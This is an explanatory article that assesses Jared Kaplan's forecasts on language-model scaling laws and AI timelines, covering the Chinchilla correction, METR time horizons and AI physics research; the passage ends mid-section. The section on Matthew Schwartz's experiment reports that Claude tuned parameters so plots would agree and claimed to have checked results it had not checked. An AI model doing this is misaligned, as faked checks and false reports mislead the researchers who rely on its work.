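# Jared Kaplan's forecasts on scaling and AI timelines, and how they have held up

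## Kaplan's forecasts and how they can be scored

Jared Kaplan is a theoretical physicist who moved into artificial intelligence in 2019 and has since made public forecasts about how fast it will improve. He co-led the research behind the 2020 paper that set out scaling laws for language models, the AI behind chatbots. He is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. His forecasts range from the narrow statistical claim that bigger models will predict text better to a 50% chance that AI will mostly replace theoretical physicists by about the end of the 2020s. Several have no deadline, and the deadlines he did give fall in 2027 or later.

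As a graduate student at Harvard in the 2000s, Kaplan worked with the theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed on scattering amplitudes, which give the probabilities of particle interactions. He told Wolchover (2026) that he moved from physics to AI because he thought AI would progress faster than almost any science in history (*Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, Quanta Magazine). He did his scaling research at OpenAI while holding a post at Johns Hopkins University. In January 2021 he and six colleagues quit OpenAI to found Anthropic.

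Kaplan has a large financial interest in the subject of his forecasts. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus credits him with about 242 million shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, and lists him among the stockholders selling in the offering. After the shares began trading in November 2026, The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each co-founder was worth more than $20 billion. Confident talk about AI progress helps the price of those shares, which is a good reason to hold him to his exact words. It doesn't make the forecasts wrong, however, and he made the earliest of them a year before Anthropic was founded.

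### The 2020 scaling laws

A language model takes in some text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 3 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because real text is partly unpredictable.

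Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly six per parameter per token. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They later use reinforcement learning, in which they give the model tasks and reward it for doing them well. The 2020 laws describe only pretraining.

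To find them, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They then measured each model's loss on text that they had kept out of training. Three equations fitted the results, one each for parameters ($N$), tokens of data ($D$) and compute ($C$):

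$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ depend on how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter for the forecast because they determine how fast loss falls with scale. Each law assumes that nothing else limits the model's performance. The parameter law requires ample data and full training, the data law requires a large model, and the compute law requires the best model size for the budget.

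Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5% ($2^{-0.076} \approx 0.95$), and using ten times the compute cuts it by about 11% ($10^{-0.050} \approx 0.89$). With ten times the compute, a model's loss would fall from 3 to about 2.67, and its typical probability for the right token would rise from 5% to about 7%. These are small gains for a lot of money, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes them as diminishing returns. By the compute law, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

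The paper also recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. It favored putting most new compute into size because the loss due to short training shrinks quickly as training goes on (its exponent is 0.76), while the loss due to small size shrinks slowly. Later researchers revised that advice.

The paper makes a modest forecast about loss and does not predict human-level AI. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better", but gave no date. They did say where the laws ought to stop working. Their recipe adds data so slowly that, at some scale, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so the two laws contradict each other. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens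 and $10^{4}$ petaflop-days of compute (nearly $10^{24}$ operations), give or take a factor of ten. They admitted that they had no theory of why the laws hold, which made it hard to know when to trust them. They also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at the tasks people care about.

### From loss to human-level AI

In later forecasts, Kaplan supplied the step that the paper left open. In the abstract of *Notes on Rapid AI Progress*, a talk to the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian physics centre, he said he expected fast progress to continue, "leading to enormous impacts on pretty much everything". The talk's catalogue number dates it to October 2022. The abstract gives no deadline or measure of impact.

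Kaplan made the argument at greater length in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, given to the US Senate on December 6, 2023. He said that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that it could start to arrive soon, "perhaps in the coming decade". As evidence, he wrote that the compute going into the largest models had been growing tenfold each year, and that better algorithms multiplied the effect of spending and hardware. He added that AI was approaching human level on many tasks, yet training a system still cost far less than the Hubble telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, which left "a lot more room for growth".

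Under the 2020 compute law, increasing compute tenfold each year would cut loss by about 11% a year. The statement makes a much broader claim, that the scaling laws showed one could make AIs "smarter in a predictable way". The paper had shown only that one could predict their loss. Predictable loss may go along with predictable gains in intelligence, but that needs its own evidence.

The statement is also heavily hedged. Kaplan noted that almost everyone who has thought their own work might be one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong. He said the systems of 2023 posed no imminent concern, and that safe AI might be easy to build. Even for the nearer term, he said only that AI "could" bring benefits such as faster progress on cancer treatments and cheaper energy "in the next few years".

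Six months later, Kaplan (2024) promised to explain why it was "plausible" that AI would be better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. He was to do so in *Human Level AI by 2030?*, a talk to string theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. By April 2025 his timeline seemed to have shortened. According to the notes for a podcast episode by Azhar (2025), *Are we ready for human-level AI by 2030?*, Kaplan now thought human-level AI was likely in two to three years. A week after the episode came out, he gave another Perimeter talk, titled *Human Level AI by 2030* (Kaplan, 2025). The two dates are compatible, since two to three years from April 2025 is before 2030, but the talk's title is a reason not to rely too heavily on the shorter forecast.

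In a June 2025 talk at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, Kaplan extended the scaling argument to reinforcement learning and pointed to steady doublings in the length of task that AI can handle, according to Summify's machine-made digest, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*. Landymore's *Risky Business* reports that in December 2025 he told the Guardian that humanity would have to decide by 2030, and perhaps as soon as 2027, whether to let AI models train themselves. The next month Kaplan gave Wolchover the only forecast in the series with a numerical probability.

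| Date | Place | Claim | Deadline | Wording from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Scaling-laws paper | Larger models will keep predicting text better, along fitted power laws | None, but the laws should break at or before about a trillion parameters | Kaplan and colleagues |
| October 2022 | Perimeter Institute talk | Rapid progress will continue, with enormous impacts | None | Kaplan |
| December 2023 | Senate statement | Impact on the scale of the industrial revolution could start to arrive | "Perhaps in the coming decade", so about December 2033 | Kaplan |
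| June 2024 | Strings conference talk | It is plausible that AI will be better than humans at theoretical physics research | End of the decade | Kaplan |
| April 2025 | Exponential View podcast | Human-level AI is likely in two to three years | April 2027 to April 2028 | Azhar |
| June 2025 | Y Combinator talk | Scaling leads towards human-level AI, as AI handles ever longer tasks | None | Summify |
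| December 2025 | Guardian interview | Humanity will have to decide whether to let AI train itself | 2027 to 2030 | Landymore |
| January 2026 | Quanta essay | 50% chance that AI mostly replaces theoretical physicists and writes papers as good as the best of theirs | January 2028 to January 2029 | Wolchover, quoting Kaplan |

### Rules for scoring

Verdicts should rest on Kaplan's own words where they are available, as they are for the paper, the Senate statement, the two talk abstracts and the Quanta quotation. The podcast date and Landymore's article are weaker evidence, because the date comes from a show's publicity and the article reports on another outlet's interview. The Y Combinator digest is weaker still, and no verdict should depend on its exact wording. The Senate statement mostly uses "we", meaning Anthropic, but Kaplan submitted it under his own name, so it is fair to hold him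 to it.

Forecasts by Anthropic and Kaplan's colleagues should not count toward his record. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", at or above the level of Nobel laureates in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* attributes that forecast to the company, its chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, and notes that other employees may not share it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark also put the chance that an AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. Kaplan's Guardian forecast is about a similar subject, but it gives a date for a decision rather than for an event.

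The strength of a claim matters as much as its date. Even if AI still trails physicists at the end of 2030, it may have been reasonable in 2024 to call it "plausible" that AI would catch up by then. A 50% forecast is easier to test, though a single miss settles little. If a sceptic had put the same event at 5%, a miss would favour the sceptic over Kaplan by only about two to one (95% against 50%), while a hit would favour Kaplan by ten to one. Redwood Research makes a similar point about Anthropic's forecast, reading "we expect" as roughly 50% and warning against drawing much from a single miss. Several misses would be stronger evidence, but not as strong as if the forecasts were independent, because Kaplan's forecasts all rely on the same trend and would tend to fail together.

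Kaplan does use "will", the strongest word. In the Quanta essay, he says that if people are building a collider in ten years, "AI will be building the collider". This is an unhedged prediction for about 2036, conditional on a collider being built then. "Will" also appears in the sentence about AI writing papers as good as those of Arkani-Hamed or Edward Witten, another celebrated theorist. That sentence directly follows the 50% estimate and explains it, so it is fairer to read it at the same odds.

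That estimate also combines a prediction about what AI can do with one about how institutions will respond, and the first could come true without the second. 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), a physicist's blog post, accepts Kaplan's claim about the technology for the sake of argument but still rejects his conclusion. Universities want to hire people who can win grants, which AIs won't apply for, and funding for staff is often separate from funding for equipment. Physicists might hand most of their own work to AI, but some subfields would adopt it and others would forbid it. AI could therefore write papers at Witten's level while nearly every theorist kept their job. The argument seems right, so the predictions about papers and jobs should be scored separately. The Guardian forecast should be split in the same way, because AI might become able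 to train its successors without any government making a decision about it.

4gravitons also offers a usable test for the papers, which is whether physicists get excited about them, learn from them and find them reliable, as they do with Witten's. "Human-level AI" needs a similar test, because neither the talk titles nor the podcast notes define it. Redwood Research had the same problem with "powerful AI", so it listed work that such a system should be able to automate, including AI research itself and most white-collar jobs that can be done remotely. Kaplan comes closest to a test of his own in the June 2024 abstract, with its comparison to human physicists.

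It is fair to read a loose deadline as the latest date its wording naturally allows, so "the end of the decade" means December 2030 and "two to three years" from April 2025 means April 2028. A forecast has held if what it predicted happened by the deadline, partly held if only a separable part of it did, and failed if the deadline passed without it. A forecast whose deadline has not yet passed is open, unless what it predicted has already happened. Forecasts without deadlines are judged by whether the trend they describe has continued.

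## Whether the scaling laws held and scaling kept working

The 2020 paper's advice on how to spend compute was wrong, and developers followed it for about two years. Its broader claim, that more compute would keep making AI better, has held up well, although Kaplan has since widened what he means by it.

### How to divide the compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote, and developers went on to prioritize model size. OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) were all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

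In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models to remeasure the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens. They traced the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, varied model size while holding compute fixed, and fitted one equation to all the results. These three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow about equally. With 100 times the compute, the 2020 rule gives 29 times the parameters ($100^{0.73}$) and 3.5 times the tokens ($100^{0.27}$), while the 2022 rule gives ten times as many of each.

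They then tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had only 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat both Gopher and the still larger Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The comparison with Gopher is an unusually good test of the rule because the two models differed mainly in how their developers divided the same compute between model size and training data.

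Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 error on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. The 2020 team used one long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the rate had come down, and their losses were higher than necessary. Two later studies found that this explains little of the gap.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed instead to how the 2020 team counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left embeddings out of the count because the curves looked cleaner without them. Embeddings hardly matter in a large model, but in a model with about 10 million other parameters they make up half the total. Pearce and Song rewrote Chinchilla's equation with the 2020 way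 of counting, simulated models in the 2020 size range, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used over 900 training runs to reproduce the 2020 result and then corrected it step by step on two collections of web text:

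| Training setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Drop that schedule, and tune the optimizer settings for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities, and ignoring it understates the compute of the smallest models by about 90%. Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In 2020 it lasted so long that small models reached their best stopping point before it ended. The starting value is above 0.73 because it reproduces the 2020 team's raw fit of 0.88, before they adjusted it for batch size (the amount of text in each training step).

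Pearce and Song find that the counting accounts for nearly the whole gap, while Porian and colleagues find that it accounts for less than half of it. Porian and colleagues' estimate is probably more reliable, because it comes from models of up to about 900 million parameters, while Pearce and Song's own experiments stopped below five million. Both studies end up near 0.50. So does *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which the research group Epoch AI re-analyzed the 2022 data and disputed the original confidence intervals. According to Pearce and Song, the re-analysis raises the lowest of the three 2022 estimates from 0.46 to 0.51.

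*Skaling* (2026) reuses one part of the 2020 paper, an equation that couples model size and data so that a shortage of one changes the benefit of the other. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla equation simply added a separate term for each. *Skaling* combines the 2020 coupling with Chinchilla's exponents. On one set of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of that of Chinchilla's equation, though the advantage almost disappeared at the farthest extrapolation.

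The 2020 advice failed, and Kaplan has accepted the correction. In his June 2024 slides, he assumes that parameters and training text grow together, so training compute rises with the square of model size. Developers have since moved even further from the 2020 advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers now train small models on far more text than that because they are cheaper to run.

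### Where the laws would break

The breakdown Kaplan and colleagues expected follows from their exponents. If tokens grow only as compute to the power 0.27, then under the data law the loss can fall no faster than about $C^{-0.03}$, but the compute law predicts that it falls as $C^{-0.050}$. These are straight lines with different slopes on a logarithmic plot, so they must cross.

Their estimate for the crossing, about $10^{4}$ petaflop-days ($8.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations) and $10^{12}$ parameters, depends heavily on rounding. The published constants give about $10^{4}$ petaflop-days with the growth rule for data in the paper's appendix, but about $10^{5}$ with the slightly different rule in the main text. The higher figure is within the factor of ten they allowed.

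Training Gopher already took $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ operations, two thirds of the central estimate. In slides from June 2024, Kaplan put the largest training runs at about $10^{25}$ operations, roughly twelve times the estimate and slightly above the top of its range. He also described models with $10^{12}$ parameters as increasingly common.

Nobody encountered the contradiction, because developers had dropped the training recipe that produced it. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, the loss can fall as about $C^{-0.048}$ under the data law. That is almost the same exponent as in the compute law, so the two lines barely converge.

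The compute law did bend, though. Hoffmann and colleagues saw curvature in their results and fitted an equation in which the loss approaches a floor, set by the unpredictability of text itself:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Including the floor $E$ makes the predicted improvement much smaller. Under the 2020 compute law, going from Chinchilla's budget to $10^{25}$ operations should cut the total loss by about 13%. Under Epoch AI's refit of the 2022 equation, the same increase should cut it by about 3%, from about 1.97 to 1.91. This is because ten times the compute, split optimally between model size and data, removes about a third of the loss above the floor, and that part is already small.

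The 2020 paper expected some levelling off and conjectured that the crossing, at a loss of about 1.7, marked the point where language models of this type would have extracted all the reliable information in text. The 2022 paper estimated the floor at 1.69, and the refit put it at 1.82. The agreement is striking, but it may be luck, because the 2020 and 2022 papers used different text and split it into tokens differently.

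This forecast partly held. The laws broke before the stated point, although mostly because of unforeseen measurement errors. The conjecture that performance would reach its maximum there looks wrong, since developers have gone well past $10^{24}$ operations and their models have become far more capable. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that a small step towards the floor might bring a large gain in ability.

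### Why the exponents have their values

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed the kind of theory that the scaling-laws paper had lacked. Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function of $d$ variables. Cut the space of inputs into $N$ small cubes with sides of length $s$, one cube for each parameter, so that $N = s^{-d}$. If the network fits a straight-line approximation inside each cube, its error is proportional to $s^2$. The loss goes as the square of the error, so

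$$L \propto s^{4} = N^{-4/d}$$

and the exponent is $4/d$. Halving the sides of the cubes takes $2^d$ times as many parameters, which is why progress is slow when $d$ is large. Here $d$ counts the independent ways in which the data vary once the network has discarded what doesn't matter for its task. It is usually far smaller than the number of raw inputs. The exponent of 0.076 for language would imply a dimension of about 53.

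Sharma and Kaplan tested the idea by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks, whose number of inputs they varied from 2 to 19. The exponents matched $4/d$ closely. When the task split into independent parts, the part with the highest dimension set the exponent, as they had predicted. A simple image classifier also fitted the prediction on one dataset of small photographs, though the trends on three others were less clear.

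The results for language were disappointing. In a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, they measured a dimension of at least 90, while an exact match needed 53. This is still consistent with the theory, which says only that the exponent should be at least $4/d$. But any dimension above 53 would have passed that test, and their method of measuring dimension becomes unreliable above about 20. They admitted that a real match would have been "more exciting".

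*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), which Kaplan co-wrote, extended the theory to data and distinguished two kinds of scaling. In variance-limited scaling, one resource stays fixed while the other becomes very large. The gap between the loss and its limit then shrinks in proportion to $1/x$, where $x$ is the amount of data or the width of the network, whatever the data are. In resolution-limited scaling, one resource is effectively unlimited and the other is the bottleneck. The exponent then depends on the dimension of the data, as in the cube argument.

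They found striking agreement with $1/x$ across several kinds of network and dataset, mostly using very small models or very little data. For resolution-limited scaling, artificial tasks again matched $4/d$, but they called the relationship on real image datasets "less clear". Two further experiments support the idea that the exponent comes from the inputs. Merging the categories a classifier had to tell apart left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot.

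Large language models are closer to the resolution-limited case, where the theory is weaker. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three explanations for this kind of scaling. One rival explanation, which Bahri and colleagues credit to Marcus Hutter, attributes the power law to the uneven frequency of the features to be learned, many of which are rare. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) attributes it to redundancy instead. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues against treating Kaplan's two kinds of scaling as separate regimes, since a model always has a bottleneck that follows one exponent and a surplus resource that follows the other.

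Sharma and Kaplan also predicted that a network's design would affect the exponent mainly by changing $d$. Researchers are still working on that question, as in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026). *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) concludes that it remains unclear how such theories carry over to large language models. The theory has held up on artificial tasks, but nobody has shown that it explains the exponents behind Kaplan's forecasts, which still rest on extrapolating a trend.

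### Whether scaling would continue

By 2022, Kaplan was telling physicists that rapid progress would continue. Late in 2024, several news outlets reported that the leading labs were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs, and people began to talk of a "wall".

At the June 2025 Y Combinator talk, according to a transcript from the site CEO Interviews, the interviewer asked Kaplan what evidence would convince him that the curve was changing. He replied that he mostly used scaling laws to check whether training was broken. If a model fell short of the curve, he would first suspect the network's design, a hidden bottleneck or a problem with numerical precision. He said it would "take a lot to convince me" because over the previous five years, whenever scaling had seemed to fail, "it was because we were doing it wrong".

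Taken alone, this answer would make the claim impossible to refute, since any shortfall could count as a mistake. It is still a sensible working habit, just as a physicist whose apparatus seems to create energy would check the wiring first. Porian and colleagues traced much of the error in the 2020 exponents to poor tuning, which lends Kaplan some support. But they also found that better tuning lowered the loss considerably for small models and only slightly for large ones, so poor tuning had made scale look more valuable than it was.

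The claim can be tested if there is a limit to what can be blamed on faulty training. If training is at fault, someone should be able to find the fault, and fixing it should return the loss to the curve. A shortfall that several labs shared, and that persisted through another tenfold increase in compute, would be hard to explain by mistakes. There is no public evidence of such a shortfall, but it would be hard to see from outside because the labs rarely publish the losses of their largest models. Kaplan said in his December 2025 Guardian interview that progress might level off, though he didn't expect it to.

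He has also extended the claim to reinforcement learning. His main evidence in the June 2025 talk was a study in which Andy Jones, working alone with perhaps a single graphics chip, found that playing strength at the board game Hex rose in straight lines as training compute grew. A result from one board game is weak evidence for a law about general-purpose AI. Sharma and Kaplan had also warned in 2020 that scaling in reinforcement learning might be hard to describe quantitatively, because the data change as the model learns.

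Gains from reinforcement learning count towards Kaplan's 2022 forecast, which was about AI progress in general, but they don't show whether pretraining still brings improvements at the old rate. The forecast would be hard to prove wrong if any new method could count towards it, so it matters whether Kaplan already had reinforcement learning in mind. Leiphone's *5 年前的机密文档被泄露*, an October 2026 article in Chinese, suggests that he did. It describes a 2021 Anthropic research roadmap that surfaced in a copyright case, and names Kaplan as its author. According to the article, the plan was to build large generative models with long memories and refine them by reinforcement learning, using both automated rewards and human feedback. The team was preparing for models with a trillion parameters or more, and wanted to know whether using reinforcement learning to teach models to use tools would scale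 better than supervised learning, in which a model copies worked examples. The plan has no deadline to score, but it is evidence against the idea that Kaplan turned to reinforcement learning only after pretraining had disappointed.

The limited supply of text is the most concrete reason to expect pretraining to slow, and the Chinchilla correction made the limit more pressing. In his 2024 slides, Kaplan put the largest training sets at about $10^{13}$ words and the whole human-written internet at about $10^{15}$, a hundred times more. Under the 2020 rule, that much text would have been enough for about 25 million times the compute. If model size and training text grow equally, as Chinchilla recommends, it is enough for only 10,000 times. At the tenfold yearly growth in compute that Kaplan described to the Senate in 2023, the text would last four years, until about mid-2028. Kaplan called the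 shortage "a real concern" but expected video and unused text to keep it from blocking progress.

The reserve of unused text may be smaller than those figures suggest. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), the company told a court that September that it had to collect essentially all publicly available text to build a general-purpose model. Anthropic was defending itself against music publishers and had reason to stress how much it needed, and it may not have trained on everything it collected. Still, a company that has already gathered the public web must look elsewhere for the next tenfold increase, such as to video, AI-generated text, or reinforcement learning, which relies more on tasks than on text.

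AI progress has continued. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic considered an unreleased model more capable than any it had released. That is a developer's opinion of its own product, and it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. In October 2026, Google DeepMind did cite extra compute as one reason for a new model's above-trend score. The broad forecast that scaling would keep improving AI has therefore held so far, but there is too little public evidence to judge whether it has held for pretraining alone.

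## Whether AI is reaching human level on his schedule

Kaplan has made four dated forecasts that AI will match or replace people at intellectual work, and all four are still open. By December 2026, AI was performing at or above expert level in much of mathematics, software and physics calculation, where people can check the answer. It was weaker at judging which problems are worth working on.

| Date | Forecast | Time allowed | Latest date |
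|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | It is "plausible" that AI will outdo people at research in theoretical physics | "By the end of the decade" | December 2030 |
| April 2025 | Human-level AI is "now likely to arrive" | "2-3 years instead of by 2030" | April 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI will be able to do "most white-collar work" | Two to three years | December 2028 |
| January 2026 | 50% chance that theoretical physicists "will mostly be replaced with AI" | "Two or three years" | January 2029 |

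The April 2025 wording is from the notes to Azhar's podcast.

When Kaplan has dated the same development twice, he has moved the date earlier. For theoretical physics, his date went from the end of 2030 to January 2029, and his confidence from "plausible" to even odds. In his June 2024 slides, he wrote of being able to automate knowledge work in about five years, which means mid-2029, and his later forecast for white-collar work ends in December 2028. He also gave a range of two to three years three times between April 2025 and January 2026, so the end of the range moved nine months later. Repeating a range like this can keep a forecast from ever coming due, but the three statements are about different things. His deadline hasn't slipped so far, but it will have if he is still saying "two to three years" about human-level AI in late 2027.

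Other forecasters think such dates are possible but far from certain. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, though this is a higher bar than human level. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. AI company leaders had expected slightly too much, and what they predicted would take six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Kaplan's April 2025 forecast slipped in the same proportion, human-level AI would arrive between 2027 and 2034.

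### Longer tasks

Kaplan's main argument in his June 2025 talk was that the length of task AI can finish was doubling roughly every seven months, according to the transcript from CEO Interviews. Within a few years, he said, AI might do work that takes people weeks, months or even years. He said millions of AI models working together might then do in days or weeks what theoretical physicists would do in 50 years.

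The doubling time came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones a model completes. METR then estimates how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, as foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing, though the model may finish much faster than a person.

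METR (2026) estimated that models' time horizons doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to 2025. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By January 2026, episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026) had cited 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and foxphilip gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours.

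At the old rate, task length would have grown from one hour in March 2025 to only about seven hours by November 2026. Progress has therefore been faster than the trend Kaplan relied on. The exact pace is less certain because METR had to change its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and that by then models had nearly exhausted an expanded set too. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, so comparing it with the earlier 12-hour figure doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

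If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach about 700 hours by April 2028, or roughly four months of full-time work. If they doubled every seven months, they would reach about 145 hours, or less than one month. Even a four-month horizon might not mean human-level AI if long projects require more than completing a series of short tasks.

### Correcting mistakes

In his 2024 slides, Kaplan wrote that "planning is just a short-term task" and that the only real challenge was probably "recognizing and fixing mistakes". A simple model shows why better self-correction could lengthen tasks so quickly. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the AI goes wrong on a fraction $e$ of them, and it catches and repairs a fraction $r$ of its mistakes. Its chance of finishing with no unrepaired mistake is

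$$P = \left[1 - e(1-r)\right]^n \approx e^{-n\,e\,(1-r)}$$

where the $e$ at the base of the last expression is the usual constant, 2.718. The chance falls to 50% at $n \approx 0.69/[e(1-r)]$. An AI that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors has a horizon of about 690 steps. If it repairs 95%, the horizon doubles, even though it errs as often as before. For an 80% chance of success, the task must be about a third as long. METR's measured horizons are also shorter at 80% reliability, and many jobs need better than that.

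An experiment by Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz partly supports Kaplan's view. In December 2025, Schwartz had Claude Opus 4.5 do a calculation about the debris from electron-positron collisions, a project suited to a second-year graduate student. Every leading model failed when he asked for the whole paper in one prompt. He then guided Claude through 102 smaller tasks, using only text prompts. He described the work in an essay on Anthropic's website.

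Claude wrote a 20-page draft in three days, but had adjusted parameters to make plots agree and claimed to have checked results when it hadn't. The central formula was wrong because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system. Schwartz took hours to confirm the error, and Claude fixed it after one prompt. They finished in two weeks, after more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student.

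Claude could repair most mistakes once Schwartz had pointed them out, so its main difficulty was noticing them, much as Kaplan had expected. But Schwartz concluded that the models mainly lacked "taste", a sense of which ideas might lead somewhere. Better self-correction wouldn't obviously give them taste, because a project without errors can still be dull. Nine months later, Sous found in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that newer models still drifted during research projects, forgot earlier results and often struggled to identify the next meaningful step. The claim that long tasks need only better self-correction therefore looks too strong.

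By June 2025 Kaplan had a longer list of what AI still needed: the knowledge that people pick up over years in an organization, memory for long tasks, and better "oversight", meaning training signals for work with no clear right answer. His examples were good jokes, good poems and "good taste in research".

That list has held up better than the 2024 one. Schwartz worked around weak memory by having Claude keep written summaries that it could look up. METR's time horizons don't measure organizational knowledge well, since many of the human times come from contractors without long experience of an employer's business. On oversight, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring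 philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may be narrowing.

### The rest of the 2024 list

Reasoning was once Kaplan's biggest doubt. In the 2024 slides he described AI as worst at reasoning and mathematics, but thought the problem looked solvable because models could work step by step on "scratch pads". He was right, and mathematics is now among AI's strongest subjects. He was also right to be confident that models would learn to handle images and sound.

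He was less accurate about how AI would get better at planning. He expected it to learn by imitating people, but much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. He also estimated that people learn at least 1,000 times more efficiently than AI, but claimed that AI could transform the world without closing that gap. That claim remains untested.

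Kaplan also predicted that AI would most easily automate low-stakes work with plenty of data, such as art and programming, and that nursing might come last. Programming did come early, though in 2025 he put more weight on how easy code is to check than on the amount of data. Ease of checking also explains why AI progressed so fast in mathematics, which wasn't on his list of easy work. His prediction about art is harder to judge, because a year after calling AI "best at art and style" he named poems and jokes among its remaining weaknesses. His guess about nursing is still untested.

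### Physics and mathematics

Kaplan's physics forecasts look less bold now than they did in January 2026. In February, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) overturned a common assumption about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on how its spin lines up with its motion. Physicists had generally assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when four or more gluons interact and exactly one has minus helicity.

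*The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) gives the usual argument that the amplitude is zero. The amplitude is another quantity multiplied by the square of a gluon's momentum, which is zero because gluons are massless. The argument fails if the other quantity becomes infinite, as it can when the momenta line up in a special "half-collinear" way. The amplitudes are not zero in that case. According to a reader's comment on 4gravitons' blog, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured the formula for them and then proved it.

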